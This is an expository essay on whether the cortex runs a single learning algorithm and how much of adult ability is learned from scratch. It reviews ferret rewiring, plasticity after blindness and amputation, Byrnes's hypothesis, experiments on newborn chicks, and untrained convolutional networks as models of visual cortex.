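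The anatomy partly supports Mountcastle. Most of the human cortex has six layers, and a similar local circuit recurs in many areas. Signals from the thalamus, a relay in the middle of the brain, arrive in the fourth layer. Nearby neurons amplify the signals by exciting one another, and inhibitory neurons stop the activity from spreading too far. The motor cortex, however, has hardly any fourth layer. Mountcastle also relied on early counts that found about the same number of neurons per column in nearly every area and species, but those counts haven't held up. In 2008 Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found that the number of neurons beneath a square millimetre of cortex varied threefold among primate species. A learning rule can work in networks of many sizes, so this finding weakens the claim that columns are identical more than the claim that they share an algorithm.

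Cortical uniformity is the hypothesis that every part of the cortex runs roughly the same algorithm. One way to make it exact is to write the change in a synapse's strength as

Δ*w* = *F*(*a*, *t*; *s*)

where *a* is the activity of the neurons that the synapse joins, *t* is the teaching signal, and *s* is a list of settings, such as how fast the area learns. If the cortex is uniform, *F* is the same everywhere, and so is the rule by which neurons turn their inputs into outputs. The activity, the teaching signals, the settings and the wiring plan can all differ from one area to the next.

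Many familiar facts about the brain don't test whether the cortex runs one algorithm throughout. Nearly everyone has an area that specialises in faces, but one algorithm would also produce such an area if the same wiring delivered the same kind of input to the same place in every head. Better evidence against the hypothesis would be an area that had another area's inputs, connections and teaching signals from the start of development and still couldn't learn that area's job. Another example would be an area whose rule for changing synapses couldn't be turned into the rule used elsewhere by adjusting its settings.

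### Sending sight to the auditory cortex

Nobody has swapped everything that distinguishes two areas, but Mriganka Sur's group at MIT has swapped the inputs. Their method built on work in newborn hamsters. As *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* recounts, Gerald Schneider found that if he destroyed part of a visual centre in the midbrain at birth, surviving fibres from the eye grew into parts of the brain that normally get little or no visual input. Sur's group used newborn ferrets, and the procedure went as follows:

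1. Within about a day of birth, surgeons damaged the usual targets of the fibres from the eye. They also cut the pathway that carries sound to the auditory part of the thalamus.
2. Fibres from the eye grew into the vacated auditory thalamus.
3. The auditory thalamus kept its normal connection to the auditory cortex, so the auditory cortex now got visual signals.

The auditory cortex normally contains a map of pitch, which follows the single line of sensors in the inner ear. The retina is a surface, so a map of it needs two dimensions. Roe, Pallas and colleagues found an orderly map of the retina in the rewired animals (*A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex*). In the normal visual cortex, each neuron responds best to edges at a particular tilt, and neurons that prefer the same tilt sit together in patches. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur reported such patches in the auditory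 cortex of rewired ferrets (*Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, 2000). The patches were less regular than those in the normal visual cortex, and Sur told MIT News that there was "less graceful organization."

Learning from visual input can't fully explain this order. Later work in Sur's laboratory found that a gradient of molecules already present in the auditory thalamus helps arrange the fibres from the eye. *Visual influences on ferret auditory cortex* also reports that the auditory cortex of ordinary ferrets receives some visual input, so such input was not completely new to it.

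In a companion study, researchers tested whether the animals could use the new pathway. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) describes the design. The researchers rewired only one side of each ferret's brain and trained the ferrets to go left when they saw a light on the normal side and right when they heard a sound. Then they showed a light to the rewired side. A ferret that experienced the light as something like a sound should have gone right, but the ferrets went left.

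The researchers also destroyed brain tissue to check which route the signals took. As Makin and Krakauer recount in *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023), destroying the ordinary visual thalamus on the rewired side didn't significantly change how well the ferrets detected light. When the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the animals largely stopped responding to light on that side, though they still responded to sound. The auditory cortex was therefore processing visual signals. But an animal can detect a light without knowing the tilt of an edge, so the study didn't show that the ferrets used their new orientation maps for anything.

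Tamar Makin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, and John Krakauer, a neurologist at Johns Hopkins, chose this experiment as the first test of a much broader thesis. They argue that the cortex never reorganises, if that word means that an area takes on a new function. They count a change as reorganisation only if it passes all three of these tests:

1. The area responds to a new input or, in the motor cortex, produces a new output.
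2. It performs a computation that it doesn't perform in a normal brain.
3. The rest of the brain uses the result to guide behaviour.

The ferrets pass the first test, but only because surgeons redirected the fibres. They may pass the second, since the orientation maps are new. They do not pass the second and third together, because the behaviour required only detecting a signal, which any sensory area can do. Makin and Krakauer quote the original paper's conclusion that primary sensory areas may perform "similar, stereotypical operations on input regardless of modality".

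This conclusion is evidence against reorganisation and for uniformity. If the auditory cortex could handle visual input because it already ran much the same operations as the visual cortex, then two areas with very different jobs share at least part of an algorithm. But Makin and Krakauer call it an open question whether the experiment would have worked if the fibres from the eye had gone to the prefrontal cortex, the area behind the forehead involved in planning. So the ferret experiment supports uniformity among the primary sensory areas, the first parts of the cortex to get signals from each sense, but didn't test it for planning, language or movement.

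### The visual cortex of people born blind

Blindness from birth removes the usual input to a large part of the cortex without any surgery. Brain scans show activity in the visual cortex when blind people read Braille or listen to sounds. In one experiment, researchers aimed magnetic pulses at the back of the head to disrupt brain activity there, and blind readers made twice as many errors in Braille as when the pulses went into the air.

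Makin and Krakauer doubt that these results show a visual area turning into a touch area. The pulses did more harm over the visual cortex than over the part of the cortex that receives touch signals from the reading hand, which would be strange if the visual cortex had only taken over some of the processing of touch. The effects of repeated pulses also spread to other areas. Most of the responses to touch and sound are in higher visual areas, which get their signals from the primary visual cortex. Several of these areas process some touch and sound in sighted people too. For example, sighted people who learn to read Braille with their fingers activate an area that normally responds to printed words.

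The higher areas also tend to handle their usual subject even when the input comes from a different sense. An area that responds when sighted people see pictures of bodies also responds when blind people feel models of hands. Experiments on deaf cats show the same pattern and give better evidence of cause, because researchers can switch off a patch of a cat's cortex by cooling it. Three deaf cats were better than three hearing cats at locating things at the edge of their vision and at detecting motion. Cooling an area that hearing cats use to locate sounds removed the deaf cats' advantage in locating things but not in detecting motion. Cooling the primary auditory cortex had no significant effect on either advantage.

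At least two explanations could account for an area that keeps working on the same kind of problem, such as location, when its input changes. Its local circuit may suit that kind of problem better than others. Or the circuit may be typical of the cortex, and the area may work on location because its output goes to the parts of the brain that turn the head. The first explanation allows different algorithms in different areas, while the second needs only different wiring. Cooling the area can't distinguish them because it switches off the circuit and its output together.

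Language and arithmetic are harder to explain this way. In *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) accept Makin and Krakauer's three tests as reasonable for reorganisation in the strict sense, but deny that existing capacities explain everything. The visual cortex of people born blind responds more strongly to meaningful words, to sentences with complicated grammar and to harder sums. Similar language tasks don't activate it in sighted people. Blind people with more activity there do better on grammar tests. Makin and Krakauer had already argued that experiments on such complex tasks leave many other explanations open, at least for the primary visual cortex. Nobody has settled whether the visual cortex of blind people processes grammar or merely becomes more active when the rest of the brain is working hard.

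A study of infants makes it less surprising that language could reach the visual cortex. *Visual experience shapes functional connectivity between occipital and non-visual networks* measured which brain areas rise and fall in activity together at rest in 475 infants, 30 blind adults and 50 sighted adults. In sighted adults, activity in the visual cortex follows activity in hearing, touch and movement areas more closely than activity in the prefrontal cortex. In blind adults the order is reversed. The infants' secondary visual areas resembled those of the blind adults, and their primary visual cortex was in between. This suggests that links with the prefrontal cortex are present early and that sight later weakens them relative to the others. If so, Makin and Krakauer are right that the input isn't new, but comparing blind adults with sighted adults is a poor way to find out what an area could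 have become.

In animals, the primary visual cortex can switch very thoroughly to input from other senses. Kahn and Krubitzer removed both eyes from opossum pups four days after birth. *Short-Term Visual Deprivation, Tactile Acuity, and Haptic Solid Shape Discrimination* reports that once the animals were grown, neurons in what would have been their primary visual cortex responded to touch, sound or both. The recordings don't show whether the opossums used those responses.

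People who gain sight late provide a further test, because restoring sight should achieve little if other functions have taken over the visual cortex. Makin and Krakauer point to children born with dense cataracts who had surgery as late as age 12. They could see something immediately and even fell for some visual illusions. But *Sound suppresses earliest visual cortical processing after sight recovery* reports that such patients usually keep severe visual impairments. Each week of delay in treating an infant also lowers the sharpness of vision that the child eventually reaches. The early successes suggest that the basic wiring of the visual cortex survives without sight, though the lasting impairments show that it isn't enough for normal vision.

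### Growing up with one hemisphere

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one half of a child's cortex to stop severe epilepsy, an operation called hemispherectomy. In most adults the left hemisphere dominates language, yet children who lose it early can often learn to speak. Michael Granovetter and colleagues (2022) tested how well patients with one hemisphere recognized words, which normally depends more on the left hemisphere, and faces, which depends more on the right. The patients averaged over 80% correct on both. They did worse than people with two hemispheres, but which hemisphere remained made no significant difference.

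This is roughly what one would expect if both hemispheres run the same algorithm and each can learn either job. Makin and Krakauer offer another explanation for language, that the right hemisphere does more of a job it already had. In a typical person, scans during language tasks show activity in matching areas on both sides, though more on the left. In a person born without a left temporal lobe, which normally holds important language areas, the activity was entirely on the right, in areas that also respond to language in other people. Children who have a right-hemisphere stroke around birth also show language impairments, so the right side seems to contribute from the start.

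The two explanations are compatible, because matching areas in the two hemispheres have similar wiring as well as similar tissue. A more demanding test would be whether language can move to an area with a different job. Makin and Krakauer report that recovery after strokes around birth is often poor and that most of the children have lifelong disabilities. We might expect better recovery if the cortex were all-purpose and plenty of healthy tissue remained.

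But some of these disabilities have little to do with the learning algorithm. After a hemispherectomy, patients can't see the side of the world opposite the missing hemisphere and have little fine control of the fingers on that side. Each hemisphere gets its visual signals from the opposite half of the visual field, and most of the fibres that control the fingers cross from one side to the other. The remaining cortex may be able to learn to see the missing half of the visual field, but it receives no signals from there.

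### Whether maps in the adult brain move

Many of the best-known claims that the cortex is flexible come from studies of its maps. The part of the cortex that registers touch contains a rough map of the body, with each finger next to its neighbour and the face next to the hand. In experiments from the 1980s, researchers removed a monkey's finger and found that the corresponding patch of cortex now responded to the fingers on either side. Researchers later studied a monkey whose arm had sent no signals to the brain for years and found that the whole arm area responded to the face. According to *Implications of CI therapy for visual deficit training*, the affected area extended 10 to 14 millimetres, whereas earlier work had suggested a limit of about two.

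Makin and Krakauer object that the usual way of drawing such maps can show a takeover where none has occurred. Researchers touch each body part in turn and colour each point of cortex according to the part that produces the strongest response, so a point that responds to three fingers gets the colour of only one. In one study, researchers numbed a volunteer's index finger and redrew the map from the other four fingers. The neighbouring fingers appeared to have taken over the index finger's area. The researchers then took the scans from before the injection, left the index finger out of the analysis and got a statistically identical map. The cortex hadn't changed, because the area had already responded weakly to the neighbouring fingers, and the map showed those responses once the stronger one was missing.

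They instead attribute the monkey's face responses to signals that cross over below the cortex and reach the hand area along its usual route. Their evidence is that switching off the brainstem relay that normally carries signals from the hand abolishes these responses, while switching off the face area of the cortex doesn't. *Somatotopic Organization of the Ventroposterior Nucleus of the Thalamus in Macaque Monkeys* found similar body maps in the thalamus and the cortex of each of four infant monkeys with spinal injuries. This also suggests a change below the cortex, although the paper allows that the cortex also contributes.

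Comparing amputees with other people can't show whether a particular map has moved, because nobody knows what it looked like before the amputation. Schone, Maimon-Mor, Makin and colleagues therefore scanned three adults before planned amputations and again for up to five years afterwards (*Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, 2025). In the scanner, the participants tapped each finger, pursed their lips and flexed their toes. After the amputation, they tried to move the missing fingers, which all three could still feel.

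The maps of the hand barely changed, and the map of the lips didn't spread into the hand area. The researchers also trained a program on the scans from before the amputation to recognise which finger a person was moving, then ran it on the scans from afterwards. It was right about 90% of the time for one participant after a year and a half, 89% for another after six months, and 67% for the third after five years, all significantly better than chance. The third participant had poor control of the hand before losing it. Some analyses found that the activity patterns for the fingers were slightly less distinct after amputation. Three people are a small sample, but 26 other amputees, who had lost an arm 23 years earlier on average, had similar maps.

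Other injuries do alter adult maps. *Cutting a nerve of the hand alters the organization of digit maps* compared 21 patients who had undergone surgery to repair severed hand nerves with 30 controls. The patients had systematically altered finger maps and stronger responses. Regrowing nerve fibres often reach the wrong places, so the cortex may have been responding normally to scrambled signals. The study found no credible link between the altered maps and how well the hands worked.

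Some researchers who study phantom limb pain still defend the older view. They usually explain the pain by saying that the cortical areas for neighbouring body parts expand into the missing limb's area. *Ipsilateral inhibitory rTMS restores interhemispheric motor cortex balance* found that two amputees had unusually large motor maps of the stump, which shrank as their pain eased after treatment. *Reassessing cortical reorganization in the primary sensorimotor cortex following arm amputation* (Makin, Scholz and colleagues, 2015) found no relation between phantom pain and remapping in arm amputees. The rTMS study can't outweigh that result because it had only two patients and no untreated comparison group.

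Even if Makin is completely right about adults, we learn little about whether the cortex runs one algorithm. A trained network that stops changing keeps what it learned when its input disappears, whatever algorithm trained it. Stable maps in adults are evidence against the popular idea that the cortex constantly reassigns its territory, but that idea is about how much the cortex changes, not whether its parts work alike. Makin and Krakauer make a stronger claim about development, that an area's function is probably largely fixed at birth. But if an area's wiring fixes its function, every area could still run the same algorithm.

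### How much the areas differ

In 2016 Matthew Glasser and colleagues published the most detailed map of human cortical areas yet. They used several kinds of scan from 210 young adults to measure the cortex's thickness, its content of myelin (the fatty insulation around nerve fibres), its activity during tasks and its connections. They drew borders where more than one of these measures changed sharply, and found 180 areas in each hemisphere, more than the 52 that Yudkowsky had cited. A program trained on the map found about 97% of the areas in people whose scans weren't used to train it. This regularity is hard to explain unless genes specify a good deal about the layout.

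Brain damage has similarly regular effects. Adults with damage to Broca's area, towards the front of the left hemisphere, struggle to produce sentences that they would understand if they heard them. Damage to parts of the temporal lobe can leave a patient able to describe an object in detail but unable to recognise it. Many of these patients never fully recover. Someone who believes in uniformity can reply that the damage destroyed years of learned content and that an adult cortex relearns slowly, just as deleting a few layers of a trained network would ruin it even if every layer had learned by the same rule.

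Bosiljka Tasic and colleagues (2018) measured gene activity in nearly 24,000 cells from two distant areas of the mouse cortex and sorted them into 133 types. Nearly all the types of inhibitory neuron occurred in both areas, but most types of excitatory neuron occurred in only one. Excitatory neurons carry the cortex's long-distance messages, so some of the differences between areas may reflect where the cells send their output. Nikolas Jorstad and colleagues (2023) found the same 24 broad classes of cell in eight areas of the human cortex, in different proportions. They also found specialised inhibitory neurons in the primary visual cortex. Inhibitory neurons mostly connect to nearby cells, so differences in long-distance wiring don't easily explain the specialised ones, which makes them better evidence than the excitatory neurons that the local circuit varies.

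### When one algorithm becomes many

Byrnes accepts that areas of the cortex differ in thickness, cell shape and number of layers, but in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* he compares these differences to those between parts of one learning system, which can have different settings, wiring and teaching signals. He thinks the cortex is uniform enough that a researcher who understood how one area works really well would be well on the way to understanding any other.

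Byrnes also argues from anatomy that the older and newer parts of the cortex run versions of the same learning algorithm. The older parts, such as the hippocampus, have about three layers, the newer parts have about six, and some areas have intermediate structures. If the two kinds of cortex ran unrelated algorithms, he reasons, a halfway version should not work, just as there is no useful program halfway between one that sorts a list and one that solves logic puzzles. A single learning algorithm, however, can change gradually. His example is a ResNet, a network made of blocks that each add a correction to the signal passing through. A programmer can shrink the blocks until they vanish, and the network still learns at every stage.

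The argument has some force, but anatomy could change gradually across the cortex without computation doing the same. During development, chemical signals that fade gradually across the cortex could produce intermediate tissue even if the areas at either end worked by different rules. Nobody has shown that the intermediate areas learn by an intermediate version of the rule.

Byrnes's defence also needs a limit on what counts as a setting. A computer can run a chess program and a payroll program on the same processor, and someone could call the two programs different settings of one algorithm. By that standard, anything would count as one algorithm with different settings. One limit is description length. A description of the common algorithm plus each area's settings should be much shorter than separate descriptions of all the areas.

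Suppose, for illustration, that the common algorithm takes 24 kilobytes, as much as nanoGPT's two files. Fifty one-byte settings for each of Glasser's 180 areas would add 9 kilobytes. A table with one byte for the strength of the connection from every area to every other in the same hemisphere would add about 32 more, for a total of 65 kilobytes. If each area instead had its own 24-kilobyte algorithm, the algorithms alone would take 4.3 megabytes, about 66 times as much as the whole first design. "One algorithm" would be a fair description of the first design, but not if each area needed 20 kilobytes of settings, because nearly all the information would then be in the differences between areas.

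Both designs would fit easily into the genome. To decide between them, biologists would need to measure how synapses change in several areas and count the settings needed to turn one area's rule into another's. Until they do, uniformity is best supported in the primary sensory areas, where the ferret experiment tested it, and is more of a guess for the prefrontal cortex.

The one-algorithm claim also concerns only the cortex. If the cortex were uniform, the brain would have far fewer than Minsky's hundred sorts of computers, but still more than one. In the adult cerebellum, each of the main output neurons gets signals from a hundred thousand or more thin fibres and from a single thick one, which many researchers think carries the error signal for learning. No neuron in the cortex has that arrangement.

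## Which abilities are inborn and which are learned

Two areas of cortex could learn by the same rules and still differ at birth, if evolution had already set some of their connections to useful values. Claim (c), that people learn most of their adult abilities within their own lifetimes, depends partly on how much evolution sets in advance. There is little dispute that reading and driving are learned. Writing is only about five thousand years old and cars are much newer, so natural selection has had almost no time to build circuits for either ability. The dispute is about older and more basic abilities, such as keeping track of objects, recognising faces and controlling a limb.

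### Evolved modules, core knowledge and universal learning

Cosmides and Tooby think that the mind contains many specialised mechanisms, or modules, each of which evolved to solve a problem that human ancestors faced repeatedly. Their best-known example is a mechanism for detecting cheats. In a standard logic puzzle, people see four cards and have to choose which ones to turn over to check a rule. Usually fewer than a quarter choose correctly when the rule is about letters and numbers, but about three-quarters do when it is about who has earned a benefit. Cosmides and Tooby attribute the difference to an evolved module, but adults have had a lifetime of practice with cheats, so the puzzle can't show that the skill is inborn. The psychologist Steven Pinker brought the modular view of the mind to a wide audience in *How the Mind Works* (1997) and *The Blank Slate* (2002).

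Elizabeth Spelke, a developmental psychologist at Harvard, makes a narrower proposal called core knowledge. She thinks infants start with a handful of systems for representing objects, other agents, numbers and places, and that later learning builds on these. Much of her evidence comes from how long infants look at things. In 1985, Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung backwards like a drawbridge, with a box hidden behind it. The infants looked longer when the screen seemed to pass through the box than when it stopped at the box. Spelke and her colleagues concluded that the infants expected the hidden box to still be there, which psychologists call object permanence.

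Jacob Cannell took nearly the opposite position in 2015, on the internet forum LessWrong. He described the brain as a universal learning machine made up of a general-purpose learning algorithm, a fairly simple starting architecture and a reward system that determines what the machine learns to do. In his view, learning produces the specialised circuits of the adult cortex. Cannell allowed for some inborn responses, such as a simple form of fear that learning later refines. He estimated that learning and culture supply 99.999% of the information in an adult mind. That estimate has the same weakness as the comparison between the genome and the list of connections, because rules and chance can fill in connections besides learning.

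Cannell relied heavily on the rewired ferrets. A reader replied that rewired cortex never works as well as the original, and suggested that general learning might be an inefficient fallback for when the brain's specialised circuits fail. The reader also pointed out that many young mammals can do complicated things straight after birth. A foal stands and walks within hours, which leaves very little time for learning.

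Under Byrnes's hypothesis, only the cortex, striatum and cerebellum learn from scratch, so the brainstem and hypothalamus could still get a newborn foal onto its feet without learning. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes also allows for minor exceptions, such as a small cluster of cells somewhere in the cortex that does something useful without learning it first.

### What learning from scratch does not mean

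A part of the brain that learns from scratch still has inborn learning rules, and it may even learn something that biologists would rightly call instinctive. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem has an inborn circuit for telling good song from bad, but no instructions for singing. Another part of the bird's brain could learn to sing by trial and error, using that circuit's response as its teaching signal. Every bird of the species might end up with much the same song, even if it had never heard another bird, so the song would be learned from scratch but not from the environment.

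Neuroscientists use "plasticity" for any lasting change in the brain that particular conditions set off, so the term covers more than learning from scratch. For instance, a circuit in the hypothalamus makes a mouse more aggressive if the mouse keeps winning fights. Byrnes compares such a circuit to a counter in a computer program. Another circuit raises a rat's appetite for salt after repeated dangerous shortages. The superior colliculus, a part of the brainstem that turns the eyes towards sights and sounds, can realign its maps of the two senses when an animal wears prism glasses. Byrnes guesses that this realignment might take as few as eight adjustable numbers.

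A learning algorithm may adjust millions of numbers and usually does better with more of them, whereas it is hard to say what a bigger fight counter would be. Byrnes admits there could be cases in between, but says the examples he has come across fall clearly on one side or the other. Given his distinction, changes in the brainstem don't refute his hypothesis, and changes in the cortex don't confirm it.

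### The evidence for learning from scratch

Newborns are an obvious test of the hypothesis, which predicts that anything useful they do without having learned it comes from the brainstem or hypothalamus. Some useful behaviour clearly does come from these regions. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to another that makes them run away. In 1976, Bjursten and colleagues reported that cats whose cortex they had removed in kittenhood grew up able to walk, eat and groom themselves.

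The psychologists Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph argued in 2023 that the human cortex doesn't control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth, and gains this control slowly over the first year and beyond. Byrnes reports that they also think research on infants is full of errors because psychologists credit the cortex with behaviour that the brainstem produces. If they are right, where a young infant looks is weaker evidence about the cortex. But the cortex might already sort sights and sounds usefully before it can move an arm, so its late control of movement doesn't show that it starts out with nothing useful in it.

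Experiments on newborns are also hard to interpret. Many psychologists have believed that a newborn will copy an adult who sticks out their tongue. Others reply that newborns stick out their tongues at anything interesting, including flashing lights and bursts of music. Even when infants do show a behaviour, they may have learned it. Byrnes calculates that a three-month-old has been awake for about four million seconds, and points out that learning could begin in the womb.

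His next argument starts from cortical uniformity. If the whole cortex runs the same algorithm, something else must explain why one part handles sight and another handles planning. Learning from different inputs and teaching signals would explain it, and Byrnes can't see what else would. But areas with the same learning rule could also inherit different starting connections, as two copies of a program can start with different stored parameters. Uniformity therefore makes learning from scratch more likely but doesn't prove it. The argument also depends on the evidence for uniformity, which is good mainly for the primary sensory areas.

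Byrnes's most original argument concerns granule cells, the tiny neurons that make up most of the cerebellum. Many neuroscientists think these cells perform pattern separation. Each cell combines a few incoming signals, and with billions of cells, some combinations turn out to be useful. The next layer of neurons then learns which granule cells to respond to. Real neurons can easily use an error signal to adjust one layer of synapses, but sending errors back through several layers is at best complicated for them. This would explain a design that may look wasteful to a programmer, who would simply train both layers.

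Byrnes thinks that each granule cell's inputs are chosen at random on a small scale. If so, a particular granule cell would carry a different combination of signals in every animal. Evolution couldn't preset the next layer to make good use of that cell, so the layer would have to learn how.

A rough calculation shows why he doubts that genes specify the choice. A granule cell in the cerebellum has about four inputs. If it takes them from 16 nearby fibres, there are 1,820 possible choices, and recording one takes about 11 bits. Recording the choices of 50 billion cells would take about 68 gigabytes, nearly 90 times the size of the raw genome. A repeating rule could still fix the choices in far fewer bits, so the calculation doesn't prove that they are random. More direct evidence comes from fruit flies, which have similar cells in a structure involved in smell. The wiring of these cells differs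 between genetically identical flies.

This is good evidence about the fly, and it makes learning from scratch plausible for the cerebellum, but it is weaker evidence about the cortex. Byrnes places the cortex's pattern-separating cells in the fourth layer, which the motor cortex hardly has. Small-scale randomness also leaves larger patterns intact. For example, if all the cells in a cluster fire more when a sound gets louder, the next layer can measure loudness by adding up their activity, without learning anything.

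Byrnes says he is confident in the hypothesis mostly because he has assumed it for years and found that he could use it to explain many facts about the brain and behaviour. This is some evidence for the hypothesis, since a badly wrong assumption should have led to dead ends. However, he is judging his own explanations, and a supporter of evolved modules could claim similar success.

### Chicks in controlled worlds

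Researchers can control everything a chick sees, which they can't do with a human baby. A chick can walk on its first day and survive without a mother. It also imprints, becoming attached to the first conspicuous object it sees and trying to stay close to it. An experimenter can watch where a chick goes to find out which of two objects it recognises, or where it expects a hidden object to be. Justin Wood's group at Indiana University hatches chicks in darkness and raises each one alone in a chamber whose walls are screens, so the researchers choose every object it sees.

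In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024), Wood, Ullman, Spelke and colleagues tested whether chicks must learn that hidden objects continue to exist. For four days, eight chicks each saw a single virtual object that never went behind anything. Then two virtual screens rose from the floor, and the object moved behind one of them. All eight chicks spent more time near the correct screen during the first minute. In a harder version, a screen moved in front of the object and carried it out of sight to one side, and seven of the eight chicks still searched in the right place. Each chick completed more than 700 trials, so luck is unlikely to explain the results.

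The researchers then raised four chicks in a world where object permanence was false. Whenever the object went behind one screen, it reappeared from behind the other. These chicks saw this happen thousands of times and never saw the object behave normally, while another four grew up with a normal object. In the test, all eight chicks searched behind the screen where the object had disappeared. The four from the unnatural world could have learned its rule, because the object's movements were just as predictable as in the natural one, but they didn't behave as if they had.

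This is good evidence against a completely flexible learner that picks up any regularity in its surroundings, but it doesn't show exactly what the chicks inherit. An inborn habit of going to where the object was last visible would explain the second experiment just as well as an expectation about hidden objects. That habit wouldn't explain how chicks followed an object that a moving screen had carried away, though. Experience also matters. Wood and colleagues report that chicks develop poor object permanence if they grow up with objects that visibly jump from place to place.

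The expectation may be learned before hatching. Long before the eyes open, waves of spontaneous activity sweep across the retina. Each wave is a connected patch that moves along a continuous path, much as an object does. Many synapses grow stronger when one neuron fires just before the other, so they could encode this continuity. Wood and colleagues cite simulations in which waves and this learning rule prepare a network for visual tasks. Spelke could call the result core knowledge because it is present before the chick sees anything, while Byrnes could call it learned from scratch because his definition allows learning before birth. The chicks' behaviour doesn't establish which description is better or which part of the brain is responsible.

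In the 1980s, Gabriel Horn and colleagues at Cambridge damaged a small region of the forebrain in chicks. The chicks no longer showed a learned preference for an artificial object such as a red box, but they still tended to approach a stuffed hen. The damaged region seems to store what a chick learns, while some other part of the brain provides the attraction to hens. Byrnes proposes roughly this division.

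Chicks also learn to recognise objects quickly. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment by Wood in which 35 chicks spent a week with one object that turned back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, each chick saw the familiar object on one wall and an unfamiliar one on the other. The chicks recognised their object from the angles they had seen and from 11 new ranges of angles, even when the new view differed more, pixel by pixel, from what they had seen than the unfamiliar object did. In *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* (Wood and Wood, 2015), three still images taken 15 degrees apart were enough for chicks to recognise an object from new angles.

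Many researchers would take this as a sign of rich inborn structure, because neural networks typically train on millions of pictures. To find out how much structure the task needs, Pandey and colleagues built a virtual copy of the chamber. They recorded 10,000 images as a simulated chick moved around it, and used these images, without labels, to train networks that started with random connections. The networks developed recognition skills similar to the chicks'. When networks were trained to treat images seen close together in time as related, the same views were easy or hard for them as for the chicks.

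These were mostly convolutional networks, which apply small filters to neighbouring pixels and so start with a useful assumption about pictures. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, have much less built in. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) trained transformers on the chicks' views and found that they could also learn the task. A chick therefore gets more information than its bare chamber suggests, because it sees its one object from thousands of slightly different positions as it moves.

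However, the networks in this comparison had some help that chicks don't get. After training the networks, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to each one's output, using labelled examples from the test. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) avoided this problem by raising artificial agents that had to choose where to go, as chicks do. The agents learned to stay near their object, which resembles imprinting, but they mostly recognised it only from familiar angles, while almost all the chicks recognised it from new ones. So the chicks' views contain enough information to learn from, but those agents lacked something that chicks have.

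Chicks can't learn to recognise objects from just any picture. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* reports three experiments in which chicks learned to recognise objects with ordinary surfaces but failed with line drawings of the same objects, even when they saw the drawing turn through a full circle. An outline contains much of the information about an object's shape, so the failure suggests that the chick's visual system depends on a particular kind of input.

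### Faces, categories and brains without senses

Adult macaques have several patches of visual cortex that respond much more to faces than to other things, in about the same places in each animal. In 2017, Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues at Harvard reported on three macaques they had raised without ever letting them see a face. Their caretakers wore welders' masks. Brain scans later showed no normal face patches, although the monkeys did have patches that responded to hands, which they had seen often. They also tended to look at hands in pictures where other monkeys looked at faces.

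In a separate study, Arcaro and Livingstone found that newborn macaques already have maps of the visual field throughout the visual cortex. These maps could explain why face patches always form in the same places. A monkey that looks straight at faces sees them in the centre of its vision, so it would learn about them in the parts of the cortex that handle the centre. On this account, monkeys develop face patches through experience, on a map that comes from their genes.

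Not all the evidence fits. Yoichi Sugita reported in 2008 that monkeys raised for at least six months without seeing faces still preferred pictures of faces to those of other objects. An inborn preference outside the cortex might explain part of the difference from Arcaro's results, since Sugita measured only behaviour and Arcaro's group also scanned the cortex. It can't explain all of it, because Arcaro's monkeys didn't prefer faces. In 2020, Apurva Ratan Murty, Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues asked people blind from birth to feel printed models of faces. The models activated roughly the area that responds to faces in sighted people. These people had never seen a face in the centre of their vision, so the researchers suggested that the area's long-distance connections determine its position.

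Human infants also show organised responses to pictures very early. Cliona O'Doherty, Rhodri Cusack and colleagues reported in 2026 that they had scanned 130 two-month-olds while the infants were awake and looking at pictures from 12 categories, such as cats, birds and shopping carts. Patterns of activity in the lower part of the visual cortex already distinguished the categories. This is far earlier than an infant can name anything or reach for it reliably. But going by Byrnes's figure for three-month-olds, a two-month-old has had more than two and a half million waking seconds to learn in. (The result also doesn't show that the infants used these distinctions for anything.)

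Brain organoids are small balls of human brain tissue that researchers grow from stem cells. They have no eyes, ears or body, so they have no sensory experience to learn from. Tjitse van der Molen, Tal Sharf and colleagues reported in 2025 that neurons in organoids fire in repeated sequences, with some cells reliably firing before others. They saw similar sequences in slices of cortex from newborn mice, but not in neurons that had grown in a flat layer. So human brain tissue can organise its activity without sensory input. But Byrnes's claim is about whether the cortex's output is useful to the animal, and an organoid has no behaviour that a sequence could improve. Orderly activity may just be a good starting point for learning.

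### Networks that nobody has trained

An area can also resemble mature visual cortex without having learned anything, because of how its connections are arranged. Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner of Johns Hopkins University tested this in *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo* (2025). They built networks of several types, left their connections at random values and made the last layer very wide. Then they showed the networks pictures and tried to predict from the networks' activity how monkey and human brains responded to the same pictures.

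ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study* reports that widening the last layer of untrained networks improved their predictions of brain activity far more in convolutional networks than in other types. In monkeys, the best untrained networks sometimes predicted activity in a high-level visual area about as well as AlexNet, a well-known network trained on a large collection of labelled photographs. In people, they came close to AlexNet for early visual areas and reached about 70% of its performance for higher ones. Scrambling the pixels, so that each filter received scattered points instead of a patch of the picture, made the predictions much worse.

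This experiment is less surprising than it sounds, for two reasons. The random networks produced thousands of measurements for each picture, and the researchers used brain recordings to find the best way to combine them, which is a kind of learning. The best untrained network was also much worse than AlexNet at recognising what kind of scene a picture showed, so a network can separate pictures in somewhat the same way as the visual cortex and still be of little use to an animal. The same caution applies to the two-month-olds, since even random filters respond more similarly to two pictures of cats than to a cat and a shopping cart.

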